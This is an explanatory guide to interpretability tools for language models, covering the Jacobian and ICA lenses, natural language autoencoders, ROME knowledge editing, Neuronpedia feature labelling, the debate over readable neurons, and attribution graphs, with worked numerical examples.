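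The lens is also still limited to single tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a reading of "photo" might stand for photoperiodism or for another word that begins the same way. The most informative readings come from the middle of the model and somewhat beyond, which in Claude Sonnet 4.5 means about 38% to 92% of the way through.

It isn't yet clear how much better the Jacobian lens is in practice. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for prompts where Minerva-7B represented a word internally but did not output it. Within the most informative band of layers, the Jacobian lens found all 21 of the prompts that the logit lens found, plus four more. If the two lenses were equally good, a difference this one-sided would still occur by chance one time in eight (p = 0.125).

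The tools are still changing quickly. Neuronpedia announced an improved version called the J++ lens on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, in October 2026 and another reader, the ICA lens, in November.

### Natural language autoencoders

A list of single words can't easily express a thought such as "the user is probably not a native English speaker". Natural language autoencoders describe an activation in whole sentences. The method comes from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, and it uses two additional language models. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original:

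loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here h is the activation, z is the verbalizer's description of it, and AR(z) is the reconstructor's estimate of h from that description. The design resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that it encodes the activation as text instead of a list of features.

This takes far more preparation than fitting a Jacobian lens. Both models start as copies of the model under study, with the reconstructor cut off at the layer whose activations it has to rebuild. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began training with plain copies, the verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never received an activation as input. So they first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of ordinary texts. At that stage, the reconstructions captured about 30% to 40% of the variation between activations, and further training raised this to 60% to 80%.

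Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) page offers the method for two models, Llama 70B at layer 53 and Gemma 27B at layer 41. The user opens a prepared example or starts a chat, selects tokens and reads a description of the activation at each one. Each autoencoder covers only one layer, so the user can't follow an idea from layer to layer as they can on the PatchLens grid.

Neuronpedia introduced the feature as a way to "read a model's internal thoughts in plain English", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The training formula rewards accurate reconstruction but does not require the description to be true or even readable. The verbalizer also receives only the activation, not the prompt, so it has to guess what kind of text could have produced it.

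Some of these guesses are wrong. For a text about Korean historical records, one description wrongly listed the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* as a source the text mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims were common and stayed roughly as frequent throughout training. Most false claims were still related to the subject, and claims about broad themes were more reliable than names or quotations. Claims were also more likely to be true when they recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens, so it is safer to check a handful of tokens in a row and trust only the repeated claims.

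A description's claims about the text can be checked against the text itself, but claims about what the model is planning or suspects are harder to check because there is nothing to compare them with. One way to test them is to edit the description and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout, along with related words, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. They then added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and usually ended it with "mouse" or "house" instead. The description had evidently captured something that mattered to the rhyme, but it had also invented parts of the poem, so a description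 can be useful even when it is unreliable.

Later tests make it clearer that a description can single out one activation among many without correctly explaining it. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a monitor model had to use descriptions to pick out the true account of an activation. When the alternatives were accounts of other activations, the monitor chose the true one in all 320 comparisons. When they were fluent accounts of the same activation with one, two or four false claims, it chose the true one only 56% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes the same position in its title.

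Researchers disagree about whether more training helps. In the original experiments on Claude models, the rate of unsupported details stayed flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that unsupported details increased during standard training on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. It proposes a training method that slows this increase. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Bazzani and Mossing, who also worked on the original method (Mossing only), found that performance on all their tests improved early in training, but long training could worsen performance on some. Their extensions, which include reading several layers and positions together, reduced the number of false claims.

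### Locating and editing a fact

Unlike a patch, which lasts for one run, knowledge editing changes the model's weights so that it gives a new answer from then on. KnowledgeDebugger lets users do this through a graphical interface. It builds on LM-Debugger, a 2022 tool that listed the top ten tokens at each layer and let users switch individual MLP neurons on or off. Another predecessor, the LM Transparency Tool (2024), displayed the main routes that information took through a model to reach a prediction.

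In KnowledgeDebugger, the user types a prompt and presses a button to see the top ten tokens at every layer. To edit a fact, the user enters the subject ("Elon Musk"), a sentence with a gap for the subject ("{} was born in") and the new answer ("Germany"), and picks one of several editing methods. The edit goes into a queue with an on/off switch, so the user can compare the model's answers with and without it. Users can save an experiment as a file and share it. Choosing a model is less convenient because somebody has to select a configuration file on the server.

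One of the editing methods, ROME, treats an MLP's output weights W as a lookup table. A pattern of neuron activity for the subject, the key k, goes in, and information about the subject, the value v, comes out. ROME calculates a new value v* that leads to the desired answer and changes the weights as follows:

W_new = W + (v* − Wk) uᵀ / (uᵀk), where u = C⁻¹k

Multiplying W_new by k gives exactly v*, so the model now retrieves the new information for the subject. The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text and is meant to limit the edit's effect on other subjects.

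The formula divides by uᵀk, so the change to the weights becomes very large when uᵀk is close to zero. Earlier research found that this can happen when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. Benz and colleagues reproduced it in GPT2-XL with an edit that moved China to Antarctica. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose 50-fold. An edit that made Paris the capital of Germany didn't cause this damage, because "Germany" came in the middle of the prompt. The tool also includes a corrected version of ROME, which avoided the collapse.

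ROME edits one layer, and the tool can suggest which one using causal tracing, a form of activation patching in which the source and target are the same prompt. In the target run, noise scrambles the subject's name. The original activations are then restored one at a time to find where this best recovers the right answer.

Rewording a prompt can change which layer causal tracing identifies for a fact. The result shouldn't change much if the method finds where the model keeps that fact. When Benz and colleagues traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT2-XL, they got layer 16 with "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 with "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". For the Space Needle, they got layer 18 or 14 depending on the wording. The results usually fell in the same broad region, and the researchers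 caution that they tried too few facts for a firm conclusion.

Even a stable trace might not help much in choosing which layer to edit. For Musk's birthplace, the trace pointed to layer 7 and the tool's default was layer 17, but editing either one gave similar results. Benz and colleagues also cite a more systematic study by Peter Hase and colleagues (2023), which found that the best layer to edit is largely unrelated to the one that causal tracing identifies.

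This makes sense because tracing looks for a place where restoring the original information brings back the old answer, while editing only needs a place where new information can override it. Many layers may allow that. The Musk edit looks like a case of overriding. Before the edit, the first hint of South Africa appeared at layer 39. After the edit at layer 17, "Germany" was the top token by layer 24. If the edit had just replaced one birthplace with another, "Germany" should have emerged at about the same depth as "South Africa". So the new answer isn't evidence that the model had stored the old one at layer 17.

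## Finding features and judging what they mean

Dragging a whole activation from one prompt to another can't show which part of it changed the answer. Features break the activation into smaller parts, but the user then has to find the relevant ones. Neuronpedia offers two ways to search about 50 million features and other directions.

### Searching by label and by text

The user can search the written labels. Typing "England" brings up features whose labels have a similar meaning, so one labelled "British places" might appear. This is quick, but it only works if the labels are good. A search for "England" would probably miss an England feature labelled "proper nouns". Searching labels can also return features that have nothing to do with the user's prompt.

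The other way is to enter a text. The site runs the model on it and lists the most active features, whatever their labels. In April 2025 Neuronpedia added a version that searches token by token. Searching by text suits the comparison between the England and France prompts.

It's tempting to take the feature at the top of the list as the explanation. But how much a feature directly favours "London" over "Paris" also depends on its direction:

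direct effect on Δ ≈ activation × d · (u_London − u_Paris)

In this formula, d is the feature's direction, and u_London and u_Paris are the rows of the unembedding matrix for the two words. Suppose feature A has an activation of 40 and a second factor of 0.01, while feature B has an activation of 8 and a second factor of 0.3. Feature A adds 0.4 to the logit difference and feature B adds 2.4, so B has six times the effect even though it is a fifth as active. The formula ignores the final normalisation and any indirect effects the features might have through later layers.

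In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) give an example of an unhelpful top result. They gave GPT-2 small a short story that used the word "bank" four times and listed the most active components, which are similar to features, at each occurrence. At layer 6, a component for words that follow "a" ranked first for a bank with "counters, accounts, and vaults", and a component for finance ranked second.

In the same story, the last "bank" is a riverbank, but finance components were still active there because the sentence up to that point was about a financial bank. The words "of earth" came only afterwards. Users can avoid misreading these lists by covering up the text to the right of the token when they judge whether a feature makes sense.

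### What a feature page contains

Each feature has its own page on Neuronpedia. Feature 8970 in a dictionary for layer 32 of Qwen3-32B has the label "clamping", which, according to the page, was written by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a lightweight Google model. The page draws on 16,384 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 2.1 million tokens, from the Pile, a public collection of texts.

"Clamping" could refer to a surgeon closing a blood vessel, a programmer keeping a number within limits, or a government clamping down on protest. The other parts of a feature page help show which meaning applies.

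**Top-activating texts** are the passages in which the feature was most active, with the relevant tokens highlighted. If every passage were about surgery, the label "clamping" would be too broad. If the highlighted token always came just before "clamp", the feature might be predicting that word.

**Promoted and suppressed tokens** are the tokens whose logits the feature raises or lowers most. The calculation multiplies the feature's direction by the unembedding matrix, which amounts to applying the logit lens to the feature. Like other logit lens readings, these lists can look meaningless for features in early layers.

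**Activation density** is the share of tokens on which a feature is active. A feature active on one token in 10,000 would appear about 210 times in 2.1 million tokens. One active on one token in a million would appear about twice, which is too few to support any label. A feature active on a fifth of all tokens is unlikely to represent anything as specific as clamping.

**The live test** runs the feature on text the user writes. *Announcing Neuronpedia* explains that the site offers this test because the top-activating texts can be misleading. The test also helps with patterns too long to fit in a 128-token passage, such as a reference to something 500 tokens earlier.

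The page also lists the features whose directions are most similar to this one, which makes it easier to spot near-duplicates.

### Features for the input and features for the output

Some features respond to something in the text, such as the name of a country. Others are easier to understand from the token that comes next. In "The capital of England is", a user might find an England feature at "England" and a feature that promotes "London" at "is". The page for the "London" feature could look puzzling because it would highlight words like "is", "in" and "to".

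Lin calls these "say" features. One of his examples, feature 14110 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, had the label "citation numbers", but the token after the highlighted one was always "8", so a newer labelling method called it "say 8". The promoted tokens didn't help here because they were unrelated to the number. They were the best clue for feature 5943 in layer 21, whose old label was a mixture of locations, political words and code, because they were all cities.

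It's worth checking the highlighted tokens, the tokens after them and the promoted tokens before deciding what a feature means. The live test can also help. A feature that promotes "London" should be active at the end of "The capital of England is", but not necessarily at "London" in "London is a large city". A feature that responds to the word "London" should be active in the second case, but not necessarily in the first.

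The same problem affects neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" to the output for two unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatic description covers when it activates but doesn't mention "John".

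### How automatic labels are made and scored

Nobody could label millions of features by hand, so language models write most of the labels. For years, Neuronpedia's main method followed one that OpenAI published in 2023. A language model receives passages in which a feature is active, along with the feature's activation at each token, and describes the pattern.

In June 2025, Lin introduced np_max-act-logits, a method that shows the labelling model the tokens that most strongly activate a feature, a separate list of the tokens that follow them, and the tokens the feature most promotes, then prompts it for a very short answer. For one feature, this replaced a 23-word description with "sounds". Neuronpedia used the method for layers 16 to 25 of the Gemma-2-2B transcoders and shows the resulting labels by default in its attribution graphs. Lin notes that a model working mostly from lists of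 tokens may miss subtler patterns in longer texts, although he had not yet found an example.

Labels also depend on what the labelling model has been told to look for. Lin and colleagues worked with a small model trained only on Python code. The usual methods gave its neurons labels such as "snippets of code", which applied to everything the model read. A method written for Python gave more specific labels, such as "for loop and its iterable".

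To score a label, researchers give it to another language model, which predicts where the feature will be active. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduces five scoring techniques for sparse autoencoder features. Predicting how active a feature is at each token (simulation) is much harder than deciding whether it is active anywhere in a passage (detection).

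*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) reports 95% accuracy on a detection test of neuron descriptions for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which AI agents wrote after running experiments on each neuron. The test used random text for comparison, which makes it fairly easy. Random passages seldom mention a country, so a judge could do well on an England neuron even with the label "countries". A small error rate also matters more when a feature is rare. If a feature is active in one passage out of 1,000, a judge that misclassifies 5% of both active and inactive passages will raise about 50 false alarms for every passage it correctly identifies.

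Liu and Han tested labels written by human experts. The experts examined 150 randomly chosen components from three models and labelled 127 of them with high confidence. A second expert then wrote new test sentences for each labelled component and found 121 labels supported and six partly supported. The second expert knew the original labels, which may have made agreement more likely.

Neither result gives an error rate for labels like "clamping", which a lightweight model writes without running experiments. Lin's examples show that the 2025 method can correct bad labels, but not how often its own labels are wrong. It's safest to treat an automatic label as a first guess.

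### Checking a label by hand

Liu and Han's experts followed a procedure that needs no programming:

1. Read the strongest examples and write down a short guess at what they have in common.
2. Read some weaker examples too. If the strongest are all about England but the weaker ones mention Scotland and Wales, the feature may respond to Britain as a whole.
3. Write a few texts that should activate the feature, and near-copies that shouldn't.
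4. If the feature seems to depend on context, delete the earlier text bit by bit until the feature is no longer active.
5. Change the label to fit the results, and test the new label on new texts.

Near-copies of a sentence matter most because they can prove a guess about a component wrong. One component in GPT-2 small had the label "After". It scored 22.4 (ignoring the sign) at "after" in "I went outside to play after I finished my homework", but only 1.0 when "when" replaced "after". Those scores would also fit a component that responds to one event following another. But the component scored 22.7 in "The puppy ran after the ball", where "after" has nothing to do with time, so it evidently responds to the word and not to that one meaning.

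Another component, labelled "Gaming language", scored 21.5 on advice about when to fight a dragon in a video game and 0.2 on a sentence with almost the same grammar about when to leave before dinner. A third was described as responding to repeated section headings. It also responded, somewhat less strongly, when "Cat:" appeared a second time in a line of nonsense about animal noises, so its label was probably too narrow.

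For a feature with the label "England", the user could try these invented sentences:

| Test sentence | What a strong activation would suggest |
|---|---|
| She was born in England. | The label may be right |
| She was born in France. | The feature responds to countries in general |
| She was born in Scotland. | It responds to Britain |
| She was born in New England. | It responds to the word, whatever place it refers to |
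| She was born in Manchester. | It responds to places in England, even without the word |

A feature may activate strongly for some inputs and weakly for others. If its activation is 30 for England and 6 for Scotland, "England, and weakly other parts of Britain" is a better label than either "England" or "Britain". These tests show only what activates the feature. To find out how it affects the answer, the user has to change its activation with steering.

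### Faults in the dictionaries

A well-tested label still describes only one feature in one dictionary, and another dictionary might divide the same activations differently.

A feature in a small dictionary can split into several in a larger one. One feature for England, for example, may become separate features for English football, English history and English towns. If a user switches off the football feature and the model still answers "London", the other England features may be producing that answer. Neuronpedia hosts a set of dictionaries for GPT-2 small dedicated to feature splitting.

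Features can also absorb one another. Suppose the model's activation vector for "England" is the sum of two perpendicular vectors of length 1, one for countries in general and one for England. A dictionary could represent it with two features, each with an activation of 1, for a total of 2. It could also point the England feature halfway between the two vectors, so that this feature alone would rebuild the sum exactly with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. Training often penalises total activation, so it favours the second solution. The country feature would then be active for France and Spain but not for England, and a user might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't treat England as a country.

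*God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an overview for general readers, reports that different teams got different results when they mapped the same model. It also warns that features can be vaguer than their labels. A feature labelled "God" might activate on anything vaguely religious or awe-inspiring, and sometimes on text with no apparent connection. One precaution is to repeat the search in a second dictionary for the same layer, if there is one. Melissa Wessel's free tool NP-Feature-Compare displays two Neuronpedia features side by side.

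Perhaps most worryingly, researchers found in 2025 that sparse autoencoders produce seemingly interpretable features even on models with random weights. Such a model has learned nothing, but it still turns different words into different activations, so a sparse autoencoder can find a direction that is active mainly for "England". The top-activating texts would look just as convincing as those of a real England feature. A sensible label is therefore not evidence that the model has learned a concept, let alone that it uses one.

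### ICA Lens

ICA Lens, now available on Neuronpedia, finds directions without training a dictionary. It uses independent component analysis (ICA), a statistical method much older than language models.

If we score a large number of activations by how far they point in some random direction, the scores tend to form a bell curve. A direction that stands for something specific should behave differently, with scores near zero for most tokens and very large ones for a few. Excess kurtosis is one way to measure this:

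excess kurtosis = average of ((score − mean) / standard deviation)⁴ − 3

ICA looks for a set of directions whose scores are as far from a bell curve as possible. Liu and Han applied it to a million activations from each layer of GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. The "After" component has an excess kurtosis of 298, compared with 0 for a bell curve.

Each ICA component has a positive and a negative side, which can mean different things, so a user has to label them separately. ICA can't find more components in a layer than there are numbers in the layer's activations, so it is coarser than a large dictionary. It finds many of the same directions as sparse autoencoders, along with some that no single autoencoder feature captures well. Liu and Han recommend it as a first look, before committing the resources to train a dictionary.

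They also found that components with high kurtosis tend to need less context to become active. This makes them easier to label, because the pattern is visible in the examples. Components that depend on a whole paragraph may be more interesting, but their labels need the most checking.

### Are neurons readable after all?

A user could also skip dictionaries and look at the model's own neurons. Researchers largely gave up on this because so many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Nick Cammarata argues that they gave up too early. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped establish the view he now rejects.

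From a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so a neuron with a different main job at each pole would count twice towards the 90%.

Cammarata thinks that most neurons that look polysemantic started with a single idea and expanded from it. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He now believes that the field's best-known example, a neuron in an image model that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars, responds to V-shapes. *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and to flames with the same outline, and that rounded outlines have the opposite effect.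 This makes his explanation more convincing, because a description invented only to cover cats and cars probably wouldn't predict the neuron's response to flames.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He objects that Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. The Hindustan Times reports that he also worries researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it.

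Cammarata says the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one considers a single thing. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and whether these count as one thing or three is partly a matter of definition.

The definition also makes it hard to compare his results with older ones. In 2023, the project he had started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable. Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that the old figure counted neurons for which a short explanation captured more than half of the variation in activation, which is a different test. Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, likewise warns against treating the rise from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like improvement.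 Those two figures also come from different models.

Later research supports parts of Cammarata's case. Tigges and colleagues, whose paper accompanies his essay, switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that a label based on strong activations covers most of what affects the model's predictions, though they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time in at most about 1% of cases. A neuron can still serve unrelated purposes on different occasions, as the "John" neuron does.

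Others question how far the results extend. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used, and whether the descriptions would still be accurate on gibberish, jailbreaks and other unusual prompts. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models must keep per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in error. The share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. inneratom-ai has not yet published its planned test of the 90% claim itself.

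The dispute matters in practice because Neuronpedia now has a library of 8.6 million neurons from nine models. Neurons are part of the model, so there is no reconstruction error and no risk that a badly trained dictionary has missed something. A user who can't find an England feature can look for an England neuron instead. The site's 1.3 million community explanations could cover at most about 15% of the library, so entering a text may work better than searching for a label.

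If Cammarata is right, most of the neurons will be fairly easy to label. The user will still have to work out which of them affected the answer, and a large model may use hundreds of thousands for a single token. Nanda's objection matters more when tracing one answer than when counting readable neurons. Someone counting can treat "iy" and "do it yourself" as one function with an offshoot, but someone asking why the model chose a word has to know which of the two was involved. The weaker and odder examples on a neuron's page are therefore worth reading even when its label looks right.

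## Building an attribution graph in the browser

An attribution graph is a diagram that shows which features affected a single prediction and how they affected one another. A list of active features or neurons doesn't show these effects. The graph's nodes include the tokens of the prompt, the active features and the most likely next tokens. An arrow from one node to another means that the first contributed to the second.

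On Neuronpedia, the user types a prompt, presses "Generate Graph" and gets a graph a few seconds later. According to Lin, users had made almost 5,000 graphs within about two weeks of the launch in 2025. Reading a graph takes much longer, and it's easier if the user knows how the software built it.

### From a prompt to a graph

The software first runs the model on the prompt and records how strongly each attention head attended to each token and how much normalisation rescaled the activations. It then treats these values as fixed.

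The software then replaces each MLP with a transcoder, which imitates the MLP's output using a few active features. The imitation is imperfect, so the software calculates the difference between the two outputs at each layer and token position and adds it back as a constant, called an error node. With the error nodes included, the modified model produces exactly the same logits as the original, but only for this prompt. Ameisen and colleagues, who developed the method, call the modified model a local replacement model.

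Freezing attention and normalisation makes the arrows easy to calculate. In the original model, a more active Texas feature might change where a later attention head attends, so its effect on another feature wouldn't be proportional to its activation. With attention and normalisation frozen, one feature affects the next only through multiplication by constants and addition, so doubling the Texas feature's activation doubles its contribution.

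The weight of an arrow, or edge, from a source feature s to a target t is:

edge weight = a_s × w(s → t)

Here a_s is the activation of the source feature, and w(s → t) is how much each unit of that activation adds to the target. The target can be a later feature or the logit of a possible next token. w(s → t) includes the effect of every route from s to t that doesn't pass through another feature. These routes can stay at the same token position in the residual stream or go through attention heads to a later position.

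An edge therefore represents a direct effect. If the Texas feature activates a second feature, which then raises the score of "Austin", the graph shows this indirect effect as two edges. Apart from any constant bias, the edges into a feature add up to its score before the transcoder removes negative values. The calculation is exact in this sense, but only for the frozen substitute.

One backward calculation from a target gives all its incoming edges. Some older methods reran the model after switching off each active feature in turn, which Hanna and colleagues say takes a lot of compute even for small models. The new method still slows down on long prompts because each extra token adds more active features.

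### A small example

The graph below uses invented numbers for the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". It has two features, one at the word "Dallas" for Texas and one at the word "is" that promotes capital cities.

| From | To | Edge weight |
|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" in the prompt | Texas feature | 6 |
| Error node | Texas feature | 2 |
| "capital" in the prompt | Capital-city feature | 4 |
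| Error node | Capital-city feature | 1 |
| Texas feature | "Austin" | 4 |
| Capital-city feature | "Austin" | 2 |
| Error node | "Austin" | 2 |

The edges into the Texas feature add up to an activation of 8. Attention has to carry the feature's effect from "Dallas" to "is". Suppose a single head does this, with 80% of its attention on "Dallas". If full attention would add 0.625 to the logit of "Austin" for each unit of activation, then w is 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, and the edge weight is 8 × 0.5 = 4. The capital-city feature has an activation of 5 and a w of 0.4, so its edge weight is 5 × 0.4 = 2.

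To rank the nodes, the software turns the edges into each node into shares that add up to one. The Texas feature supplies half of the input to "Austin", and the other two nodes supply a quarter each. "Dallas" in turn supplies three quarters of the input to the Texas feature, so its influence on the answer is 0.5 × 0.75, or 37.5%. In a larger graph, the influence of one node on another is the sum over all paths between them:

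B = A + A² + A³ + …

In this formula, A is the table of shares. The first term covers paths of one edge, the second covers paths of two edges, and so on.

The shares ignore sign, so a feature that lowers the score of "Austin" by 4 counts as much as one that raises it by 4. Influence indicates how much a node matters, and the user has to look at the edges to see the direction of its effect.

### Pruning

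A full graph is too big to view at once. In the models that Ameisen and colleagues studied, roughly a hundred features were active at each token position, and even a short prompt could produce millions of edges. The software therefore keeps only the most influential nodes, by default enough to account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then removes the weaker edges between them.

Ameisen and colleagues tried several settings on a prompt that asks for an acronym. The completeness score in the table measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph explains.

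| Pruning setting | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Lowering the setting from 0.95 to 0.8 removes more than three quarters of the nodes but lowers the completeness score by only about a fifth. The researchers say they picked the default by hand, as a compromise between keeping the important paths and making the graph readable. If a path breaks off without an obvious origin, loosening the setting can show whether pruning removed the missing step.

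### Reading backwards from the answer

The interface has four panes. The first shows the whole graph, and the second lists the nodes that contribute most to the selected node and those that receive most from it. The third shows the selected feature's page, with the texts that activate it most and the tokens it promotes. The fourth holds whatever the user keeps.

The simplest approach is to start at the output. Clicking "Austin" lists its strongest inputs. The user opens the first feature and checks whether its label fits the texts. If the feature seems relevant, the user pins it to the fourth pane. Clicking the pinned feature lists its inputs, and the user continues backwards until the path reaches the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found labels written by people more reliable than automatic ones, though even imperfect labels let them find a lot of structure.

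Several of the pinned features usually have similar roles. In the acronym prompt, which begins "The National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different spellings and contexts. Only the word's initial D mattered for the acronym, so the researchers combined the three into a supernode. They generally wanted the features in a supernode to promote one another and to affect later nodes in the same direction.

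The user then names the supernode. Grouping and naming only change how the graph looks, so a convincing name is not evidence. To share the result, the user copies the page's address, which contains the pinned nodes, the groups and their names. A reader who opens the link can check the individual features and may group them differently.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Hanna and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The prompt never mentions Texas, but the model needs something like it to get from Dallas to Austin. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had already found Texas features in other models that answered this question.

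The link to the Gemma graph lists 26 pinned nodes: three words from the prompt, 22 features and the output. The pruning setting is 0.6, which is stricter than the default. The researchers sorted 19 of the features into five supernodes.

| Supernode | Token position | Features | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| capital | "capital" | 5 | 1 to 15 |
| state | "state" | 2 | 0 and 6 |
| Texas | "Dallas" | 6 | 4 to 20 |
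| preposition followed by place name | "is" | 2 | 18 and 19 |
| capital cities / say a capital city | "is" | 4 | 7 to 21 |

The Texas features are active at "Dallas", the first token that indicates which state the prompt is about. One of them, in layer 20, is also active at "is". A feature active at two token positions counts as two nodes. The second node suggests that information about Texas had reached the position where the model produces its answer.

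The name "preposition followed by place name" looks odd for features at "is", which isn't a preposition. The features presumably respond to words such as "in" and "near" in other texts, and here they help predict that a place name comes next. The last supernode contains feature 5943 of layer 21. If it comes from the same dictionary as Lin's example, it's the feature whose promoted tokens were all cities.

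The graph supports the explanation that the model goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, but it doesn't show that this is the only route. Dallas and Austin often occur in the same texts, so features for Dallas might also raise the score of "Austin" directly. The user can look for edges that lead from "Dallas" to the answer without passing through the Texas supernode, and compare their weights. Hanna and colleagues tested the Texas route by turning the Texas features down and California features up, which changed the answer to "Sacramento".

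### The keys on the cabinet

The second graph is about grammar. After "The keys on the cabinet", the verb should be "are", because the subject, "keys", is plural. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun, "cabinet", would write "is".

Hanna and colleagues traced Gemma-2-2B's prediction for this prompt and grouped the features into named supernodes. Next to the graph, they show a feature that appears to be active at the ends of plural subjects. In this prompt, the subject ends at "cabinet", so the feature would be active at a singular word. A user who looked only at the highlighted word could easily mistake the feature for one about furniture.

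As with "London" and "Paris", what matters is the difference between the two scores. The following numbers are again invented.

| Feature at "cabinet" | Edge to "are" | Edge to "is" | Effect on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A verb comes next | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Plural subject | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Singular noun | 0 | 1 | −1 |

When both verbs are among the outputs in the graph, the user can click on each and compare their edges. If the user clicked only on "are", the feature for verbs would be at the top of the list, although its effects on the two verbs cancel out. The plural-subject feature adds 3 to the difference between the verbs and the singular-noun feature subtracts 1, leaving "are" ahead by 2.

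A second graph for "The key on the cabinet" would provide another check, because features that appear only with "keys" are more likely to explain the plural verb.

### What the graph leaves out

The cabinet graph can show that information about the plural came from "keys", but not why an attention head attended to "keys" rather than "cabinet", because the software recorded the attention pattern and held it fixed. The graph therefore doesn't explain how the model identified the subject, which is arguably the most interesting part of the question. The 80% in the small Dallas example is also unexplained.

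Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts where this made their graphs "essentially useless". One was a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt, which doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. A word can also look unimportant because it acts through attention. "National" had very little influence in the acronym graph, and the researchers suspect that it mainly affected where the model attended.

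Error nodes represent what the features failed to reconstruct. They have no incoming edges, so a path traced backward stops when it reaches one. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled letters, for malware. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal features got their input.

An attribution graph shows only active features, but sometimes the model gives an answer because a feature stayed off. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are normally suppressed when a question is about a person it knows, so the graph for such a question leaves them out. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

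The substitute matches the model's output on the original prompt but may compute it differently. To check, the researchers switched off features in the real model and measured how other features responded. Ranked by size, the effects followed roughly the order the graphs implied, with a correlation of 0.72. When the researchers made the same changes inside both the model and its substitute, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged over further layers, so a long chain of edges deserves less trust than a short one.

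The user's choices can also make a graph misleading. A supernode may combine features that do slightly different things, and the fourth pane contains only what the user chose to pin. Someone who expects to find Texas will probably open features with "Texas" in the label first. It's sensible to go back to the output and open its strongest unpinned inputs before sharing a graph.

Each graph covers a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and looked for a feature that was active in all of them, but found none. Different features promoted the same word in different contexts, so a feature that explains "Austin" here might play no part when someone rewords the question. Hanna and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to combine graphs for many prompts into one account of how a model performs a task.

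### Using the replacement score

The replacement score measures how much of the output's explanation runs through features. It is the share of influence on the output that starts at the words of the prompt:

replacement score = sum of B(output, word) over all the words in the prompt

Every path starts at a word or an error node, and nothing leads into an error node, so a path that starts at a word passes only through features. In the small example, "Dallas" has an influence of 0.375 and "capital" has 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, so the replacement score is 0.575. The other 0.425 comes from error nodes.

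The completeness score is less strict. For each feature and the output, it takes the share of direct input that does not come from error nodes. It then averages these shares, weighting each node by its influence. The small example scores about 0.76 because most of the input to each node is explained, even though the unexplained parts add up along the paths.

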